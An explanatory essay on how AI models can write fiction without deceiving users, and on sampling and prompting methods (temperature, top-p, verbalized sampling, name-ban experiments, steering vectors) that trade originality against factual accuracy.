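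A user may ask a real factual question in the middle of a role-play. Suppose the user is playing a sailor in 1750 and the assistant is playing the ship's surgeon. The user writes, "My head really does hurt. How many paracetamol can I take?" Paracetamol didn't exist in 1750, and "really does" suggests that the user is no longer speaking as the sailor. The assistant should drop the role, give accurate advice, and offer to continue the game afterwards.

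It is often harder to tell whether a question is part of the game. A child playing pirates may ask the assistant, who is playing the captain, for the capital of Australia because the story needs it or because of tomorrow's homework. The assistant can say "Canberra" in the captain's voice, which is correct in both cases and doesn't interrupt the game. When the true answer fits the scene, the assistant has little reason to give a false one. When it doesn't fit and a wrong answer could do harm, the assistant should step out of the role even if the user probably meant the question as part of the game, because a short interruption is better than a dangerous mistake.

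### Duties that survive a creative request

When an assistant responds to a creative request, it can write things it doesn't believe, but only inside the work. Anything it says about the work, itself or the world outside the story is still a sincere assertion.

An assistant must tell the truth about what it has made. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a non-rhyming poem in which every line has exactly nine or thirteen syllables. The assistant can invent the poem's content, but the user is relying on the syllable count, which a model may get wrong. A good reply therefore presents the poem, says that the assistant tried to meet the limit, and suggests checking. OpenAI marks it as a violation to give the poem without this warning when the assistant is very unsure of the count.

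The assistant also must not claim originality that it can't establish. When it suggests a company name, it doesn't know what names it has given to other founders, and a name that seems new may already belong to other companies. "Nobody has ever used this name" is a factual claim about every company in the world. If the assistant has searched a company register, it can say which register and what it found. Otherwise, it can say that the name seems less common than the usual choices and that the founder should check whether it's taken before using it.

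Honesty also limits what an assistant can claim about randomness. An assistant that picks Peru when someone wants a random Spanish-speaking country may be drawing from a strongly skewed distribution of answers. It can say the choice was random if it ran a random-number program. Otherwise it should just name the country or, if the user is running a prize draw, explain that its choices may not be evenly spread. In an OpenAI example, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and the assistant says it is flipping an "imaginary coin", which is honest because it doesn't claim to have flipped a real one.

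When the assistant offers an idea as workable, it should be honest about how confident it is. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, with more care when mistakes are serious. A café owner choosing a name can judge the suggestions herself, so the assistant need only say something like "I like the second one best", which is clearly a matter of taste. Someone who wants an unusual way to fix a leaking gas pipe can't judge the answer safely, so the assistant must tell them that the situation is dangerous and that they need a professional, however inventive they asked it to be.

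The ban on fabricated sources also covers made-up quotations, survey results and customer reviews whenever readers will take them as real. Advertising copy is a common example because it is both creative and factual. OpenAI's three draft tweets for a bakery differ widely in style, but all of them give the discount as 40%. An assistant could add a pun to any of them, but not a claim that nine out of ten mothers prefer this bakery, unless it came from an actual survey.

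Finally, the assistant should make clear when the invention ends. Readers can't tell fiction from fact by the wording alone, so a paragraph of invented history followed immediately by one of real history will confuse them. A short phrase such as "outside the story" or "the real siege lasted longer" is normally enough. The assistant doesn't have to attach a warning to every poem, because readers of a poem about a talking fox already know it is fiction.

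### What a reasonable user expects

The rule about reasonable users is vague, and different people have different expectations. An adult who asks for a ghost story knows that the ghost is invented, but a seven-year-old may not. A person who is losing touch with reality may start a spy game for fun and come to believe that the messages are real orders. A rule based on what a typical user would understand doesn't protect that person.

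OpenAI has made some allowance for differences between users. In October 2025, it extended its self-harm guidance to cover signs of delusions and mania, and it now wants the assistant to acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. In December 2025, it added principles for teenagers that rule out some kinds of immersive role-play. Both changes suggest that a standard based on an imaginary average adult doesn't suit everyone.

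A better standard would consider both what a reasonable user would understand and what the actual user seems to understand. The assistant can assume that a user understands fiction until it sees a sign that they don't. After that, continuing the spy game helps sustain a false belief. A human author who knew this and carried on would be deceiving the reader, even if other readers would have understood.

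Role-play can mislead users when a character's lines could also be about the assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions an actor who delivers a line about his life being too short so that the audience will think he is really dying. Similarly, a companion character that begs the user not to log off because it will cease to exist could make the user wonder whether the software behind it is in danger, even if they know the character is fictional. The assistant should avoid such lines or quickly explain that they are only part of the story.

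### Readers who never saw the request

Under the traditional definition of lying, a speaker can lie only to the person he addresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two criminals who know the FBI is tapping their telephone. If one tells the other a false time for a pick-up to fool the agents, he deceives the agents but doesn't lie to them. By the same reasoning, an assistant doesn't lie to anyone when it writes a convincing fake press release for a user who knows it's fake.

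This is one reason a rule against lying isn't enough, and why OpenAI's inclusion of third parties matters. Still, an assistant can't control what people do with its text, and almost any sentence can mislead someone who sees it out of context. A villain's speech in a play could circulate as a real politician's words, but an assistant would be unreasonable to stop writing villains for that reason.

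An assistant can imagine how the text would read without the request that produced it. If most readers would still recognise it as invented, as with a sonnet or a chapter about dragons, the assistant doesn't need to do anything. If many would believe it, the assistant should consider how much harm that would do and how easily the text could include a sign that it is invented. A separate note is less useful because people seldom copy it along with the text. A fake medical bulletin for a film prop can name an imaginary hospital and an imaginary disease and still look just as convincing on screen.

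### Creativity as an excuse for guessing

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and invent an answer to a difficult factual question. Suppose a user writes, "Be creative and tell me when my village church was built," and the assistant is 30% sure that the answer is 1843. If it writes a charming paragraph about the masons of 1843, the date still has a 70% chance of being wrong, and the charm may make the user less likely to check it.

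Searle's question about mistakes settles most such cases. If the church turned out to date from 1790, the user would say the assistant had got it wrong, so the date was a sincere assertion. The request for creativity applied to how the assistant told it. If the user had asked for a legend about how the church was built, nobody would call the legend mistaken, and the assistant could have invented details, such as the devil making the tower crooked.

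Some guesses are especially hard to recognise because every possible answer looks equally plausible. OpenAI's example is an MD5 hash, a string of 32 letters and digits that a program computes from a piece of text. A model may have memorised the hash of "hello", which appears widely online, but if it tries to produce the hash of "gremlin", which doesn't, it will almost certainly write a string that looks right and is wrong. OpenAI wants the assistant to recommend a tool that can compute the hash. It considers a wrong hash a violation even if the assistant adds "I believe", and a worse one if the assistant states it without qualification.

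OpenAI ranks factual answers in this order, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking applies only to answers that can be right or wrong. An assistant that expressed doubt about the events in its own fairy tale would spoil the story without making anyone better informed.

### A stricter rule against lying

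In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers what he calls a first brainstorm of a replacement for the spec's rule on lying. It tells the assistant "do not lie or otherwise say that which is not, no matter what", but allows exceptions. The first covers pleasantries and users who can tell from the context that they shouldn't rely on the assistant for the truth, including those who clearly ask for untrue statements.

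A reply on thezvi objects that a default against saying untrue things would rule out fiction entirely. The exception is meant to prevent that, and it clearly covers requests beginning "write a story about", but the reply's point is that the default would still influence the model.

Part of this objection disappears if the rule covers only what the assistant asserts. A novelist writes many false sentences without asserting them, so an assistant with a rule against *asserting* what it doesn't believe could write fiction without an exception. The rest of the objection is about training. A model trained to avoid false statements might write less inventive stories however carefully its developers word the rule, and only experiments can show whether it does.

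Mowshowitz's proposal also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's approach, under which an explicit instruction can permit a lie to someone who expects the truth. His first exception depends on what the user expects, so it would not by itself excuse Fred. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives one argument for the company's more permissive approach. If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

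That argument is stronger when a user wants help writing a message to keep a friend's surprise party secret. The user has a good reason for a small deception, and a company that forbade it would be interfering. The argument is much weaker when a developer wants to deceive the assistant's own users, who haven't agreed to it and can't easily find out.

OpenAI could adopt the stricter rule with almost no loss to creative work. Stories, satire, role-play and even a detective game with a lying suspect don't require deceiving anyone who expects the truth, because they all depend on users knowing that the content is invented.

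## Sampling and prompting for less likely answers

Even when an AI assistant is free to invent anything, it tends to invent the same things, such as a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Developers can get more varied answers without retraining the model. They can change the sampling rule, which picks tokens from the model's probabilities, or change the prompt, which alters the probabilities themselves. Some companies don't offer the settings needed to change the sampling rule, but anyone can change a prompt.

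### Temperature

A temperature of *t* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula in this form:

*p*ₜ(*i*) = *p*(*i*)^(1/*t*) / Σ *p*(*j*)^(1/*t*)

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 2 the power is ½, so we take the square roots, 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316. Dividing each by their sum, 1.600, gives new probabilities of about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

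This setting hurts when only the most likely token begins a correct answer, because accuracy falls from 70% to 52%. It helps when all three tokens begin good metaphors, because the chance that two users get the same metaphor falls from 54% to 39%. The formula has no term for truth or quality, so it changes the probabilities the same way in both cases.

Real vocabularies also contain tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at any given point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 such tokens share 0.1% of the probability equally, while the three good tokens share the rest in the same proportions as before. The chance of picking a nonsense token rises to 26% at temperature 1.5 and 86% at temperature 2, because there are so many of them, even though each one is still very unlikely.

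### How much variety temperature adds

People often describe temperature as a language model's creativity setting. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 2-Chat 70B, now an old model, in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024). They gave the model the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Then 36 people each rated five of the 31 stories on five-point scales, judging novelty by comparison with the story the model writes when it always picks the most likely token.

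Each one-unit increase in temperature raised novelty by about 0.3 points and made stories harder to follow by about 0.24 points. Going from the lowest temperature to the highest therefore added only about 0.6 points of novelty. The experiment used a single prompt, and the software could pick only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step. This token limit kept the stories readable and probably prevented some of the damage that a temperature of 2 would do without it.

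Later work on newer models mostly agrees. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories covered by 990 ideas from 22 to 23. At 2.0 the output was often garbled. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) reports that GPT-4 gave invalid answers to 68 of 539 word prompts at high temperature. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that temperature had no systematic effect on style. Some developers have removed the temperature setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, doesn't have one.

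Post-training helps explain the small gains. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the first token's probability only to about 0.96. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures. They attribute part of this to chat templates, the hidden markers that show a model where each turn of a conversation begins.

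When a model strongly favours one answer, moderate temperatures have little effect, so they also do little harm on questions with one right answer. In a labelling task described in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 0.657 at temperature 0, 0.636 at 1.0 and 0.650 at 1.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect. At 2.0, models' output was often so far from the required format that the researchers couldn't find a label in it.

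### Cutting off the tail

To avoid nonsense tokens, truncation rules remove unlikely tokens before the software picks one. *Top-k* keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. *Min-p* keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

Top-p, min-p and top-k each set a cutoff without checking which tokens are good. If the tokens for three metaphors have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, top-p set to 0.9 keeps the first two and drops the third. Min-p set to 0.1 keeps all three, because it keeps any token at least a tenth as likely as the top one, which here means a probability of at least 0.07. If 20 correct countries were equally likely, top-p at 0.9 would drop two of them, while top-k set to 50 would keep all 20 but also let in 30 wrong tokens.

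Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, argue that no rule of this kind can recover much variety, because models often give valid tokens lower probabilities than invalid ones and concentrate too much probability on a few of the valid ones. They found both faults across 14 models.

To study the ranking, they had Qwen3.5-35B begin a story with "In", forced it to continue with tokens from many different ranks in its list, let it finish, and had a language model score the results. The top token, "2045", led to a good story about the last library. Number 208 produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." Number 507 produced a polished sentence about a streetlamp "Inebriated by the scent of rain", and number 35,007 began a good story set in Darth Vader's castle. A cutoff that included number 35,007 would also include many tokens that produce broken words or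 stray foreign characters.

They then tried cutoffs of every size over three successive tokens. Looser cutoffs let in more invalid tokens, while tighter cutoffs discarded more valid ones, and the trade-off got worse with each token. Because such losses multiply, a cutoff that discards a tenth of the valid continuations at each of 50 steps leaves only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the valid stories. Larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better than smaller models did.

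To estimate how much the ranking reduces variety, the researchers let a model draw its first two tokens only from those already judged valid. The average distance in meaning between its answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p and 0.25 with top-p, each at the most varied setting that kept at least 80% of answers valid. Top-p did no better than using no cutoff. The results varied widely between trials, so the order of the three rules is less certain than the benefit of knowing which tokens are valid.

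### Too much probability on too few answers

Even a perfect ranking would not fix the second fault. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define validity as the total probability of all valid answers, and diversity as *e*ᴴ/*N*, where *H* is the entropy among valid answers and *N* is how many there are. Diversity equals 1 when all the valid answers are equally likely.

A model whose probabilities fall by a constant factor from each token to the next most likely one provably can't score well on both validity and variety in long answers. For example, if each token is a tenth as likely as the one ranked above it, the top two have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09. If only those two are valid, the step is valid 99% of the time, but the effective number of choices is only about 1.36. Ten such steps give 1,024 valid sequences. The model produces a valid one 90% of the time, but its output is only as varied as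 an even choice among 21 sequences. A higher temperature would spread the probability more evenly over the 1,024 but would also make invalid sequences more common.

The researchers tested this on tasks where they could list every valid answer, such as naming a random US state. For states, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the valid tokens above all others, so a cutoff set to the number of valid tokens at each step could produce every state equally often without errors, at a suitable temperature. Top-k, top-p and min-p fell short because they could only approximate that number. When the task was to produce random digits with a constraint on their sum, even the cutoff set to the exact number fell short, because the model ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones.

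The same concentration appears in commercial models. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it nearly always answered "Valparaíso, Chile". That answer is highly typical for this model, even though few people would think of it.

Some of the evidence is approximate. The judging model's verdicts matched those of human annotators about 81% of the time, and its standard was so strict that a story scoring 8 out of 10 counted as invalid. The proof about concentrated probabilities also assumes a much tidier pattern than real models have. But the ranking problem applies to every rule based only on rank, wherever it sets the cutoff. A better rule would need a separate way to check whether a token leads to a sensible continuation.

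### What steadier text costs

Developers use low temperatures and cutoffs because a base model's text tends to get worse as it gets longer. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) study this by comparing a model's entropy with its *log loss*. Entropy is the average information per token in text the model writes, and log loss is the average information per token in human text, as measured by the same model. They call a model *entropy calibrated* when the two are equal. A model rambles when its entropy is too high and repeats itself when it is too low.

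When base models of up to 72 billion parameters continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs, their text carried more and more information per token as it went on, while human text carried a steady amount throughout. This is probably because a model eventually picks a rare token and then has to continue from text unlike most of what it saw in training.

Larger models had nearly the same problem with prose, though they improved faster on programs. Cao and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of improvement typical for prose, reducing the mismatch to a tenth of its size would take ten billion times as much data.

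Lowering the temperature slightly, to between 0.8 and 0.95, reduced the excess entropy. It also raised the log loss, so the adjusted model gave lower probabilities to what people write. Instruction tuning had the same two effects and left the largest models with too little entropy. Strict cutoffs go further. They give any token outside the cutoff a probability of zero, even if a human writer chose it, so the model cannot produce some good human sentences at all.

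Cao and colleagues prove that this drawback is avoidable in principle. Their method lowers a token's probability when choosing it would make the rest of the text too unpredictable, and leaves other rare tokens alone. The method is impractical for now because it requires an accurate forecast of that unpredictability for every candidate token at every step.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

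Zhang and colleagues proposed *verbalized sampling*, which needs no access to the model's probabilities. The prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. A program can then show the user all five or draw one. The prompt can also ask for answers from the "tails of the distribution", for example only those with a probability below 0.10.

The researchers reason that typicality bias makes a model give the most typical response to any request. A model asked for one joke would therefore tell one particular joke, but asking it for a spread of jokes would make a varied set the most typical response. They tested the idea on models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured diversity in meaning on a scale from 0 to 100.

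| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Another answer, one turn at a time | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning first, then a list with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Much of the gain comes from asking for a list. By these scores, a plain list provides about 89% of the improvement for jokes, 66% for poems and 59% for stories. In human ratings of stories, asking for probabilities as well made most of the difference. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 with the ordinary prompt, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. For jokes, verbalized sampling scored only slightly higher than a plain list (3.01 versus 2.93).

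The method also recovers some of the variety that post-training removes. In a version of Llama 3.1 70B, the diversity score for poems written from the ordinary prompt fell from 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 10.8 after DPO, while the score with verbalized sampling stayed at around 30. The base model scored 45.4. Some of the lost variety was therefore still available, which agrees with Dierking and colleagues' finding that a model's default answers are partly separate from what it can produce on request.

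Average quality for poems hardly changed, but the effect varied by model. A judging model's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems rose from 60.6 to 69.7 with the basic version of the method, while GPT-4.1's fell from 68.6 to 63.7 and GPT-4.1 mini's from 61.1 to 56.5. When GPT-4.1 reasoned first, its score fell further, to 60.5, while its diversity more than doubled. A developer would have to test the method on the model they plan to use.

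Zhang and colleagues also tested commonsense reasoning and safety, and report that the method preserved factual accuracy and safety. But commonsense questions are a narrow check on accuracy, and the method can introduce errors on factual requests. If an assistant lists Canberra at 90% and Sydney at 10% as the capital of Australia, and a program draws between them in proportion, one user in ten gets the wrong answer. For a question with one right answer, the program should take the best-supported answer instead of drawing one at random.

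In a study of 18 open models, *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that asking for as many valid answers as possible in one prompt produced more varied sets than asking for one or two at a time. They scored each set by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a share of the best possible total.

### What the stated probabilities mean

The probabilities a model states can't be its chances of giving each answer in ordinary use. In one illustration from Zhang and colleagues, five coffee jokes have stated probabilities from 0.06 to 0.15. When the researchers simply asked for a joke about coffee, they got a different joke, about a mugging, all five times.

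The numbers may instead reflect how often something appears in text, which for a joke is a poor guide to how funny it is. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for US states, the averages over ten trials closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12). Asking directly for a state produced California 95% of the time. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that Zhang and colleagues made similar comparisons for countries and programming languages.

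*BehaviorBench* (2026) supports the idea that models can describe variety better than they can produce it. On nine tasks about human behaviour, general-purpose models tended to match real people's answers more closely when they stated a whole distribution than when researchers sampled their answers repeatedly. The opposite was true of models built specifically to predict behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated the distribution.

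Stated probabilities are less trustworthy as estimates of whether an answer is true. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites evidence that models' stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and is often too high. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each reduces the error. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 also helped on several question sets with a limited range of answers, but it made a small Qwen model's estimates worse on olympiad mathematics.

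Counting a model's answers across repeated samples doesn't always give better-calibrated probabilities than asking the model to state them. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), counting gave better calibration for GPT-4.1 mini, while asking gave better calibration for GPT-5.4 nano. Developers therefore have to check both kinds of estimate on each model before treating either as the probability that an answer is right.

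Stated probabilities can be less accurate for creative uses. To avoid clichés, a model only has to tell common ideas from rarer ones, and there is evidence that it can. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the limit on stated probabilities in steps from 1 to 0.001, Gemini 2.5 Flash's poems, stories and jokes became more varied. The same instruction would be reckless for a medical question, since many answers about treatment are rare because they are wrong.

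### Earlier answers, random seeds and constraints

Another approach is to keep earlier answers in the conversation and ask for a new one. In the table above, this worked almost as well as asking for a list when the task was jokes, but less well for poems and stories. It suits a user who has rejected one café name and wants another. It doesn't keep a hundred founders in separate conversations from getting similar names, because each conversation starts without the others' answers unless a developer supplies them.

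Random input can make the answers in those conversations differ. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one method, String Seed of Thought, which adds random strings to the process. A developer could also have a program pick a random word, such as "harbour" or "copper", and ask the model for a café name that suits it. Different founders would then start from different words, though some words would suit a café badly, and the model might produce a clichéd name for every one.

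Software should make random choices instead of the language model, because models do it poorly. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) found that language models have difficulty producing random numbers from a specified distribution. If a user wants a random Spanish-speaking country, for example, a program can store the correct list and pick from it with every country equally likely.

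Changing the language a model reasons in also works as a kind of seed for varied answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing reasoning languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at 2.0. Raising the temperature as well increased variety further.

Developers can also switch between models without retraining them. In a study by Liu and colleagues, the best single model achieved 23.8% of the best possible score for 50 answers on 1,000 requests from real chats. Always choosing the best model for each request would have achieved 33.0%. A small program trained to predict that choice reached 26.3% on requests it hadn't seen, so it missed most of the possible gain.

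### Banning a favourite promotes another

The most obvious instruction is to ban the cliché, but this can make answers slightly less varied. Suppose a model names its heroes Elara 70% of the time, Hemlock 20% and Rowan 10%. If a developer bans Elara and the other two names keep their relative odds, Hemlock rises to 67% and Rowan to 33%. The chance that two stories share a hero's name then rises from 54% to 56%.

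Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured this effect in 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Their main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name *i* occurs *c*ᵢ times among *N* characters, that chance is

Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

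They split the total into repeats of names that made up at least 2% of a model's ordinary output and repeats of all other names. Their averages for the chance of a match exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely names its characters.

With no special instruction, the chance of a match was 7.3%. Banning each model's 20 most common names cut repeats of those names from 7.0% to 0.2%, but repeats of other names rose to 1.4%. Google's Gemma, for example, used Hemlock 44 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this shift to other names the "balloon effect", because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. The total chance of a match still fell by more than three quarters, to 1.6%.

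Another drawback of the ban was that models turned to invented names. The share of characters in English stories with a first name found in official US name records fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B did worst. The ban led it to name far more characters, including 78 called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine, and its chance of a match rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

A vague instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't reduce repetition. Repetition went up in 13 of the 20 models, though the average increase was small enough to be due to chance. Letting models reason before writing didn't reduce it either.

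Asking for alternatives worked much better. The model wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program drew one set. This cut the chance of a match by 89%. Placeholders alone can't explain the improvement, because Elara was still the most common name for 8 of 19 models when they filled in the placeholders without proposing alternatives. But verbalized sampling doesn't take earlier stories into account. In a run of 209 stories by a small Qwen model, Elara remained the top name throughout, given to 9% to 12% of the characters.

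The researchers therefore added a program that counts names across stories. It multiplies the stated probability of each set by exp(−λ*s*), where *s* is the combined frequency of the names in the set and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two sets have stated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and only the more likely set contains an overused name, with a frequency of 10%. If λ is 10, that set's chance of being selected falls from 60% to 36%. A stricter version rejects any set containing a name with a frequency of 2% or more, unless all five sets contain one.

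The strict version reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%, and 44% of first names in English stories still appeared in the official records. But some of the repetition had shifted again, this time to first names. Models offered Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane, which the main measure counts as three different names. For first names alone, the chance of a match was 1.0%.

The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary story writing, and there is little evidence that it improved the stories. Three readers, one of them an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. Excluding ties, they found the names from the strict version more natural than the ordinary ones in 6 of 8 pairs, but judged the ordinary stories more creative in 7 of 10. Both results could easily be due to chance. Giving a character a less common name also doesn't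 necessarily make the plot less common.

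## Whether originality costs factual accuracy

A model that avoids the obvious name in a story might also avoid the obvious date in a history lesson. Some researchers think this is bound to happen, because they see creativity and hallucination as products of the same process. If they are right, making an assistant more original also makes it less reliable.

*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) gives an early version of the argument. Creativity recombines and extends what is already known, and hallucination looks similar. A model that writes a story about a lighthouse keeper and a model that invents a court case both produce fluent text about things that never happened.

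Others think the resemblance is superficial. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out that creative work doesn't have to be inaccurate, while hallucination always is. The MIT Press Reader's *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* adds that creative people search for something and judge what they find. Invention without judgement seldom produces much value. In *Beyond Noise* (2026), models invented scientific concepts 32,400 times, and only 4.7% of the results counted as "creative synthesis", as distinct from groundless fabrication.

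Many hallucinations are unoriginal. In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, 2025), one model wrote questions about made-up concepts, for example in physics, and other models answered them. The models agreed remarkably often, although the questions had no factual answers.

Many false answers come from guessing rather than creativity. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, and most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so training rewards guessing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid such errors by admitting that it doesn't know, and doing so doesn't make it worse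 at telling stories.

People who say that originality costs accuracy may mean any of three things:

- When developers change one setting for all requests, originality and error rise or fall together.
- Models use some of the same internal parts to write creatively and to get facts wrong.
- No model can be original when someone wants a story and accurate when someone wants a fact.

Only the last of these would force developers to choose.

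### Changing a setting and changing the prompt

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, gave six models 100 tasks that required new ideas in ten fields, such as quantum physics and neuroscience. Other language models scored each answer's originality from 1 to 5 and marked it as "defective" if it contained factual errors, bad logic or violations of scientific principles. The standard prompt required factual accuracy, and an alternative prompt encouraged innovation. The table gives average originality, followed by the share of defective answers, for the five models that have a temperature setting.

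| Model | Standard prompt, temperature 0.4 | Standard prompt, temperature 1.0 | Innovation prompt, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.75; 0.6% | 2.85; 1.3% | 3.08; 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.57; 4.5% | 2.62; 5.0% | 2.88; 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.90; 1.4% | 2.93; 3.2% | 3.13; 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.69; 0.9% | 2.80; 1.7% | 2.87; 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.47; 7.9% | 2.54; 8.7% | 2.67; 4.5% |

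A higher temperature increased both originality and error in every model, as one would expect from a setting that adds randomness regardless of truth. The innovation prompt increased originality more than the higher temperature did, and it reduced the share of defective answers. The prompt had the same effect on the sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, raising originality from 3.50 to 3.70 and reducing defective answers from 1.2% to 0.3%.

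The improvement may be partly a matter of definition. Yang and colleagues describe defective answers as lacking innovation or practical use, so an answer that became more original might no longer count as defective even if it still contained an error. The answers were also no longer than 70 tokens, and the innovation prompt made them slightly less feasible in all six models. Still, the results don't support the idea that originality always brings more errors.

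Another experiment changed the layer from which a model answers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally uses only the last one to choose a token. The researchers also took answers from earlier layers, checked them for correctness and diversity, and used the error rate as their measure of hallucination. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) cite this as evidence that creativity and hallucination move together across decoding settings. They note that such evidence is only correlational, and they look for a cause inside the model.

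### Disabling the parts that help with stories

Glazer and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two 2024 models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a larger block called an MLP, which processes it further. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running list of numbers, which the model uses to compute the next token. The researchers treated each attention head as one component but divided each MLP into quarters, because disabling a whole MLP damaged the text too much.

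To disable a component, they replaced its output with its average output over a reference collection of text, a method called *mean ablation*. The component then contributes the same thing to every request, so it can no longer help with a particular story or question.

Glazer and colleagues disabled the components one at a time and measured the effect on two writing tests. In the first, the model gets three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and writes a story of up to five sentences that avoids the obvious plot about filling a vehicle. A program scores the story for *surprise*, the average distance in meaning between consecutive sentences. In the second test, CS4, the model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges the result. They ranked the components by how much creativity fell without them and kept the top ten in each model.

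Then they disabled each of the ten while the model answered 2,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 real search queries from Natural Questions. For several of the ten, disabling the component raised accuracy on both sets. To check whether disabling any component would do the same, the researchers repeated the test with 200 components chosen at random. The gains from disabling the creativity-linked components were well outside the usual range for random ones.

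This is good evidence that some components help with stories and hurt performance on trivia. The researchers chose the components by their effect on stories, so the selection didn't guarantee better trivia scores. The models' answers stayed about the same length, and the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. But the published results cover only the components, out of the ten, that beat the random ones, so they don't show that everything useful for stories is bad for facts.

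The corrected answers also suggest that the test measures more than hallucination. Some corrections fixed factual errors. Qwen at first said that the 2006 World Cup took place in Italy, the country that won it, but with a component disabled it gave the right answer, Germany. Other original answers were not false, but too specific or too general. Asked in which decade the New Model Army was created, Qwen first answered "1645", which is the right year. After the change it answered "1640s", which matched the expected answer. Similarly, it went from calling hobble, pencil and dirndl types of "clothing" to calling them types of "skirt". Glazer and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from answers like these.

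### Steering toward creativity

In their next experiment, Glazer and colleagues left every component working and added a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's internal state at each token. To find one for creativity, they had the model write two stories for each of 50 sets of three words, one from the creative prompt and one from a plain prompt. They averaged the internal states over each group of stories and subtracted the plain average from the creative one. Adding the resulting vector pushes the model toward creative writing, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

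The table shows what happened to accuracy on TriviaQA and to the surprise score for stories.

| Steering strength | Llama, accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +1.5 | 47.1% | 0.049 | 38.3% | 0.077 |
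| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

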